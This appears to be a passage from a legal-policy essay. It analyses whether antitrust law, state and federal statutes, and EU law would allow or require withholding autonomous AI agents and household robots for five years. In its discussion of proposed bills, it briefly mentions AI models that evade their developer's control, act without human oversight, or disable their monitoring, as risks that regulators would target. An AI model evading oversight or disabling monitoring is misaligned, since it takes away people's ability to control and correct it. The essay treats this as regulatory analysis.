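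- *Abusing a procedure.* In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), trucking companies had allegedly opposed their rivals' license applications regardless of merit. The Court refused to protect petitions that are a sham. If Congress made developers obtain approval for new models, a group that contested every newcomer's application just to delay it could face the same charge.
- *Lobbying a private body.* The steel-tube makers lost this protection because they had packed a meeting of a private association.
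- *Side agreements.* Developers who meet to draft a bill can discuss how agents fail. If they also exchange launch dates, or agree to hold back products while Congress debates, they cannot defend that as lobbying.

The court in *Buist* may have to separate lawful statements about what the law should require from promises about what the companies would do in the meantime.

### Federal instruments

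Congress has turned an industry bargain into law before. In 1986, American appliance makers and environmental groups negotiated minimum efficiency standards and asked Congress to enact them. President Reagan refused to sign the first bill but signed a second in March 1987. Inefficient appliances left the market, as they later did under the European washing machine agreement. But the American manufacturers needed no antitrust exemption, and importers had to meet the same standards.

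Congress could also let a regulator set the limits, so that they could change without a new statute, but it would have to grant that power clearly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political significance. Whether anyone may sell AI agents is surely such a question, so a general power to make AI safe would probably not be enough.

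Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers something between a private agreement and a law. If the president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense, officials can bring companies together to write a voluntary agreement. The responsible official must certify that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General must find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defense under federal antitrust law and similar state laws, unless their purpose was to violate those laws. Officials supervise the meetings and can end the agreement early.

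In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of masks, medicines and other medical goods. That agreement had a five-year term, the same as the model agreement, but it was meant to get more goods to hospitals, whereas developers would be asking to supply less. Developers could argue that their agreement serves national defense, because the Act's definition includes protecting critical infrastructure and a dangerous agent could damage a power grid. Withdrawing every household robot this way would be much harder to justify, and a wish to avoid making systems that might have minds has nothing to do with national defense.

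Section 708 has two advantages over the Senate's proposed safe harbor. Congress has already enacted it, and it does not expire with most of the rest of the Act. But the government has to want the agreement, and developers cannot start the process by sending a notice.

### State law and active supervision

States can restrict competition in ways that private firms cannot. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court considered a California program to raise the price of raisins. Growers had proposed the program and a state commission had approved it. It allowed each grower to sell only 30% of the crop freely. The Court assumed that a private version would have been illegal, but held that the Sherman Act does not restrain a state acting as a government. It also said that a state cannot give firms immunity merely by authorizing them to break the Act.

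*California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980) turned this distinction into a two-part test. The state must clearly express the restraint as its policy, and it must actively supervise what private firms do under it. California had required wine producers to file resale prices and wholesalers to follow them, but no official set or reviewed the prices, so the program failed the second part. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board run mostly by practicing dentists had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Court held that the board needed active supervision too, even though it was formally a state agency.

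A California law that declared the model agreement lawful and left the four developers to run it would therefore fail. The state would have a better chance if the developers proposed a list of products and an official examined the evidence on each one and had the power to reject or change the proposal. A board of AI executives could not fill the official's role. The simplest course would be for the state to ban the products itself, which would leave no private decision to supervise.

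States can also act for moral reasons. California voters banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was, and most of the affected farms were in other states. The Supreme Court rejected the producers' challenge in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). A state might similarly ban the sale of AI agents because their moral status is uncertain, even if their developers were elsewhere, but Congress could override the ban.

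### Two deals with California

Carmakers and truck makers have each tried a looser arrangement with California, promising the state that they would do more than the law required. Federal antitrust officials investigated both deals.

In July 2019, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW accepted a framework for cleaner cars that would have raised the average fuel economy of new cars to about 51 miles per gallon by the 2026 model year. The Trump administration wanted to freeze the federal standard at about 37. Within weeks of the deal, the Justice Department began investigating whether the four companies had made an agreement with one another. It closed the case in February 2020 without taking action. John Elias, a lawyer in the Antitrust Division, later told Congress that the Division's political leadership had ordered the investigation the day after the president attacked the deal on Twitter. The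 Division's leadership denied acting for political reasons.

The companies had a reasonable defense. Each could say that it had dealt with the state and not with its competitors. The targets were also minimums, so any company could build a cleaner car, whereas the German carmakers had agreed on a limit.

The Clean Truck Partnership of 2023 was riskier. Truck and engine makers and their trade association promised to meet California's rules on selling zero-emission trucks even if the rules did not survive legal challenges. In return, the state relaxed other requirements and promised more time to prepare. In June 2025, the president signed congressional resolutions withdrawing California's federal permission to enforce several of its vehicle rules. The FTC, which had been investigating the partnership, closed its inquiry in August after the four major heavy-truck makers and the association disavowed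 the deal and agreed not to make another like it.

The promise to continue without a valid rule was the part most open to an antitrust challenge. A company that obeys a regulation can say it had no choice. Once the regulation is gone, only the companies' promises remain, and a plaintiff can ask why competitors made the same ones. No court ruled on either deal, so AI developers cannot tell how a judge would have treated them.

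If California wanted the four developers to give up agents, each should negotiate with the state separately, and no developer's promise should depend on the others'. The state should then hold a public hearing and adopt the terms as a regulation. If the developers relied on the promises alone, the state's approval might not satisfy a hostile federal agency, as the truck makers found.

### European legislation

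Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already bans some AI practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans took effect in February 2025 and apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU.

These prohibitions mostly concern what a system does to people or what someone uses it for. An agent is lawful if it does none of the listed things. The Act defines an AI system as one that can operate with "varying levels of autonomy". A general-purpose model's autonomy and access to tools can count toward classifying it as posing a systemic risk, but its developer then has to assess and reduce that risk and does not have to remove the autonomy.

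Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to consider each year whether the list of prohibited practices needs to change. The Commission can amend the Act's separate list of high-risk uses by itself, within limits, but to add agents or robots to the prohibited list, it would have to propose legislation and get the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Legislation takes longer, but it is a sensible safeguard for a decision that would remove whole types of product.

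EU legislators can also ban a product because people find it morally wrong. In 2009 they banned most trade in seal products, largely because of public concern about how hunters kill seals. Canada and Norway complained to the World Trade Organization. Its Appellate Body accepted in 2014 that such a ban can protect public morals, but found that the EU had applied the exceptions unfairly. Legislators did not have to calculate what sealskin buyers would pay for seal welfare, unlike the Dutch authority, which made such a calculation for chickens.

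### The three federal bills

The three main bills before Congress in December 2026 would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. None would override stronger state laws. The bills target danger, so they would not ban an agent or robot merely for being one.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed limits on that power. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists Republican and Democratic sponsors for the version introduced in July. Under that text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to be of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of one of three kinds:

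1. The model helps someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The second and third kinds describe agents that have gone badly wrong. Autonomy matters in this definition only if it could lead to a disaster. The Secretary could order a developer to stop running a particular model unattended, because an order may cover specific uses or depend on certain safeguards. But the Secretary would have to lift the order once the risk was no longer imminent.

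The time limits also make the power unsuitable for a renunciation. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding on current facts. The Secretary would need a final order and 19 renewals to keep one agent off the market for five years.

The bill would be even harder to apply to a household robot. It covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which a robot's software may not need. Even if a robot fell on a child and caused a terrible injury, that would not be a catastrophe as the bill defines it.

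Representative Lori Trahan's revision later in the year contains no binding federal safety standards, and Representative Jay Obernolte, who led the July bill with her, has not formally joined it. Senator Adam Schiff's stricter MONITOR Act, announced on December 3 (Targeted News Service), would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system. A regulator might refuse a license to an agent that disabled its monitoring, but licensing models individually would not normally give the regulator a reason to refuse all agents.

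The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting agency. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. The later discussion draft would let CAISI require developers to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

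That would ban one use of agency inside AI companies. A regulator might try to apply the oversight power to products too, for example by requiring a person to approve each important step an office agent takes. The agent would then need so much instruction that it might no longer fall under the model agreement. But after *West Virginia v. EPA*, developers would have a good argument that Congress had not clearly authorized extending the power to products.

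The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Developers could still sell agents, but selling the more dangerous ones would be expensive. Suppose an agent earns its developer $200 million a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing $30 billion in damage to third parties. The expected damage is $300 million a year, so a developer that had to pay for it would stop selling the agent. A developer with far less than $30 billion might continue, because it could not pay the full amount.

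| Bill | Main power | Could it bar the office agent? | Could it bar the household robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risk | Only while its model presents such a risk | Only if a very large model controls it and presents such a risk |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release of an advanced model | If the regulator finds its model too dangerous | Only through the model that controls it |
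| SAFE AI Act | Safety standards, limits on capability growth, human oversight | If it fails a standard; perhaps also through oversight rules | If a covered model controls it and fails a standard |

Other proposals regulate design or use more narrowly. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, so an agent with a working off switch would comply. Sen. Schiff's HALO Act, described in his office's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026), would restrict the Defense Department's use of AI in lethal strikes and domestic surveillance.

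Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This would ban a kind of AI defined by how capable it is, not by whether it acts alone or has a body. In September, senators said that none of the AI bills then before them was advancing, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Laws about AI sentience

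Legislators who have addressed the moral status of AI have mostly tried to settle the question by declaration. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 enacted laws against granting legal personhood to AI. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from becoming legal persons. These measures concern how the law should treat a system that might be conscious once it exists, and would not stop anyone from building one.

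This approach is the opposite of Schwitzgebel and Garza's policy of not building such systems. A statute that calls an AI system nonsentient doesn't change whether the system can suffer. But it would make a ban on moral grounds harder to pass in the same state, because opponents could say the legislature had already decided there was nothing to protect.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a much more restrictive proposal in *Artificial Suffering* (2021). He called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Covering research as well as sales suits his purpose, since a system could suffer in a laboratory without ever being sold. The model agreement does not cover such research, because the four developers promise only not to sell agents and robots.

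Bills on companion chatbots come closer to addressing the design of systems that seem conscious. The SAFE KIDS Act, for example, responds to concern about children who depend on chatbots for emotional support, as Sen. John Curtis's office explains in *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*. Although the bill would protect children rather than chatbots, such laws may still discourage companies from making products that appear to have feelings, which is roughly what Suleyman wanted.

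### A statute equivalent to the model agreement

A federal statute could ban the same products for the same five years. In outline, it might provide as follows:

1. *Purpose.* Congress acts to keep AI under human control and to avoid creating systems whose moral status nobody can determine. Either purpose is sufficient.
2. *Prohibition.* For five years, nobody may sell or offer to customers in the United States AI that pursues goals across sessions without step-by-step instruction, or AI that controls a physical body.
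3. *Conversion.* The prohibition also covers a business that turns a plain assistant into an agent and sells the result.
4. *Products on sale.* Sellers have six months to withdraw existing products and help customers replace them.
5. *Exceptions.* A regulator may exempt a type of product after a public hearing, for example automatic brakes or factory arms, but may not widen the ban.
6. *Enforcement.* Federal inspectors may examine products and records. Courts may order sales to stop and impose fines based on revenue.
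7. *Review.* The regulator reports to Congress every year. The ban ends after five years unless Congress renews it.
8. *Competition law.* Obeying the ban is not an antitrust violation. Agreements between competitors to do more than it requires receive no protection.

The fifth clause makes the statute less strict than the original agreement. Congress could leave the clause out, but the statute would then ban car brakes, even though the reasons for the ban have nothing to do with cars.

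| | Model agreement | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that did not sign | May keep selling, with 20% of the market to start from | Must stop selling in the United States |
| Enforcement | The firms inspect one another; a court would probably not collect their fines | Public inspectors, court orders and fines |
| Revision | The four firms can change it whenever they agree | The regulator can narrow it; only Congress can extend it |
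| Foreign developers | Bound only if they sign, but then in every country | Bound when they sell to American customers, but free elsewhere |

The FRONTIER Act's penalties show why a fine has to match the size of the business. The maximum civil fine for violating an emergency order is $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year. In the earlier two-firm example, a firm that keeps selling agents after its rival stops makes $14 billion a year, compared with $8 billion if it also stops. Breaking the law would therefore leave it $2.35 billion a year better off even after the fine, and owners who care only about money would choose to do so. The bill also provides for court orders and up to ten years in prison for willful violations, which executives would find harder to accept as a business expense.

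A ban would be hardest to enforce against foreign developers. The United States can fine a foreign company with American offices, seize its robots at the border and order American stores to stop selling its software. It has much less power over a developer with no American business that publishes its model for anyone to download. Anyone who downloaded the model could add the short program that turns it into an agent. Congress could prohibit that too, but inspectors would have to check what people do on their own computers, and a ban on publishing software could face a First Amendment challenge.

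A foreign ban gives American developers limited protection from antitrust liability. If the EU banned agents, the four developers could safely withdraw them in Europe, but they could not agree to withdraw them in the United States, because no law would require it. Even when foreign law does compel conduct, proving it can take years. Chinese makers of vitamin C, sued in 2005 for fixing export prices, argued that Chinese law had required them to coordinate, and they finally won on appeal in 2021.

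For someone worried about safety, a national ban is still useful if the most dangerous developers are in the country that adopts it. It does less for someone worried about creating possible minds. If American companies stopped and foreign ones built the same agents for the same number of customers, there would be just as many systems of uncertain moral status as before. Governments could prevent this with a treaty, which antitrust law would not block, but they would have to agree on what an agent is and let one another verify compliance.

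### Objections to a ban

Companies may shape a ban for their own benefit. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organizations asked the Senate to have the government, not AI companies, set the safety standards (ARI, 2026).

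A complete ban poses the opposite danger, because even a strict law can benefit the largest companies. A statute would stop newcomers from selling agents, which a private agreement does not do, and in the two-firm example this could raise each firm's profit by up to $5 billion a year. The firms could not lawfully organize a boycott to keep newcomers out, but under *Noerr* they can ask Congress to do it. Public hearings and votes offer some protection because startups and customers can object, but they have less money to spend on lobbying than the large firms.

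Statutes are also slow to take effect and to change. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. At the pace METR has estimated, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow more than twentyfold in that time. Outdated restrictions can last for decades. From 1865, a British law required someone to walk in front of any self-propelled vehicle on the road, and Parliament did not exempt light cars until 1896. An expiry date and a regulator that can grant exceptions would reduce this problem, but companies could lobby over both.

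The difficulty of defining an agent matters more in a statute than in a contract. Parties to a contract can send a doubtful case to a panel of experts, but a law with criminal penalties has to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and American courts can strike it down if it is too vague. A programmer should not have to guess whether a reminder service that works overnight is "pursuing a goal". To address this, Congress could limit prison sentences to people who ignore a specific order to stop selling a named product.

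The most basic objection is that customers lose useful products. A ban makes this loss worse because they can no longer turn to a developer outside the agreement. A disabled person who needs a robot to get out of bed would have nowhere to buy one. The regulator could make an exception for that robot on safety grounds, but an exception would be harder to justify if the robot was banned because it might be a person.

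Legislators can at least weigh this loss against everything the ban achieves. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, only the subscribers' share of a safety benefit counts, but a parliament can count all of it. It can also value avoiding the creation of a being that might suffer even if no customer would pay for that, which a court applying competition law cannot do.
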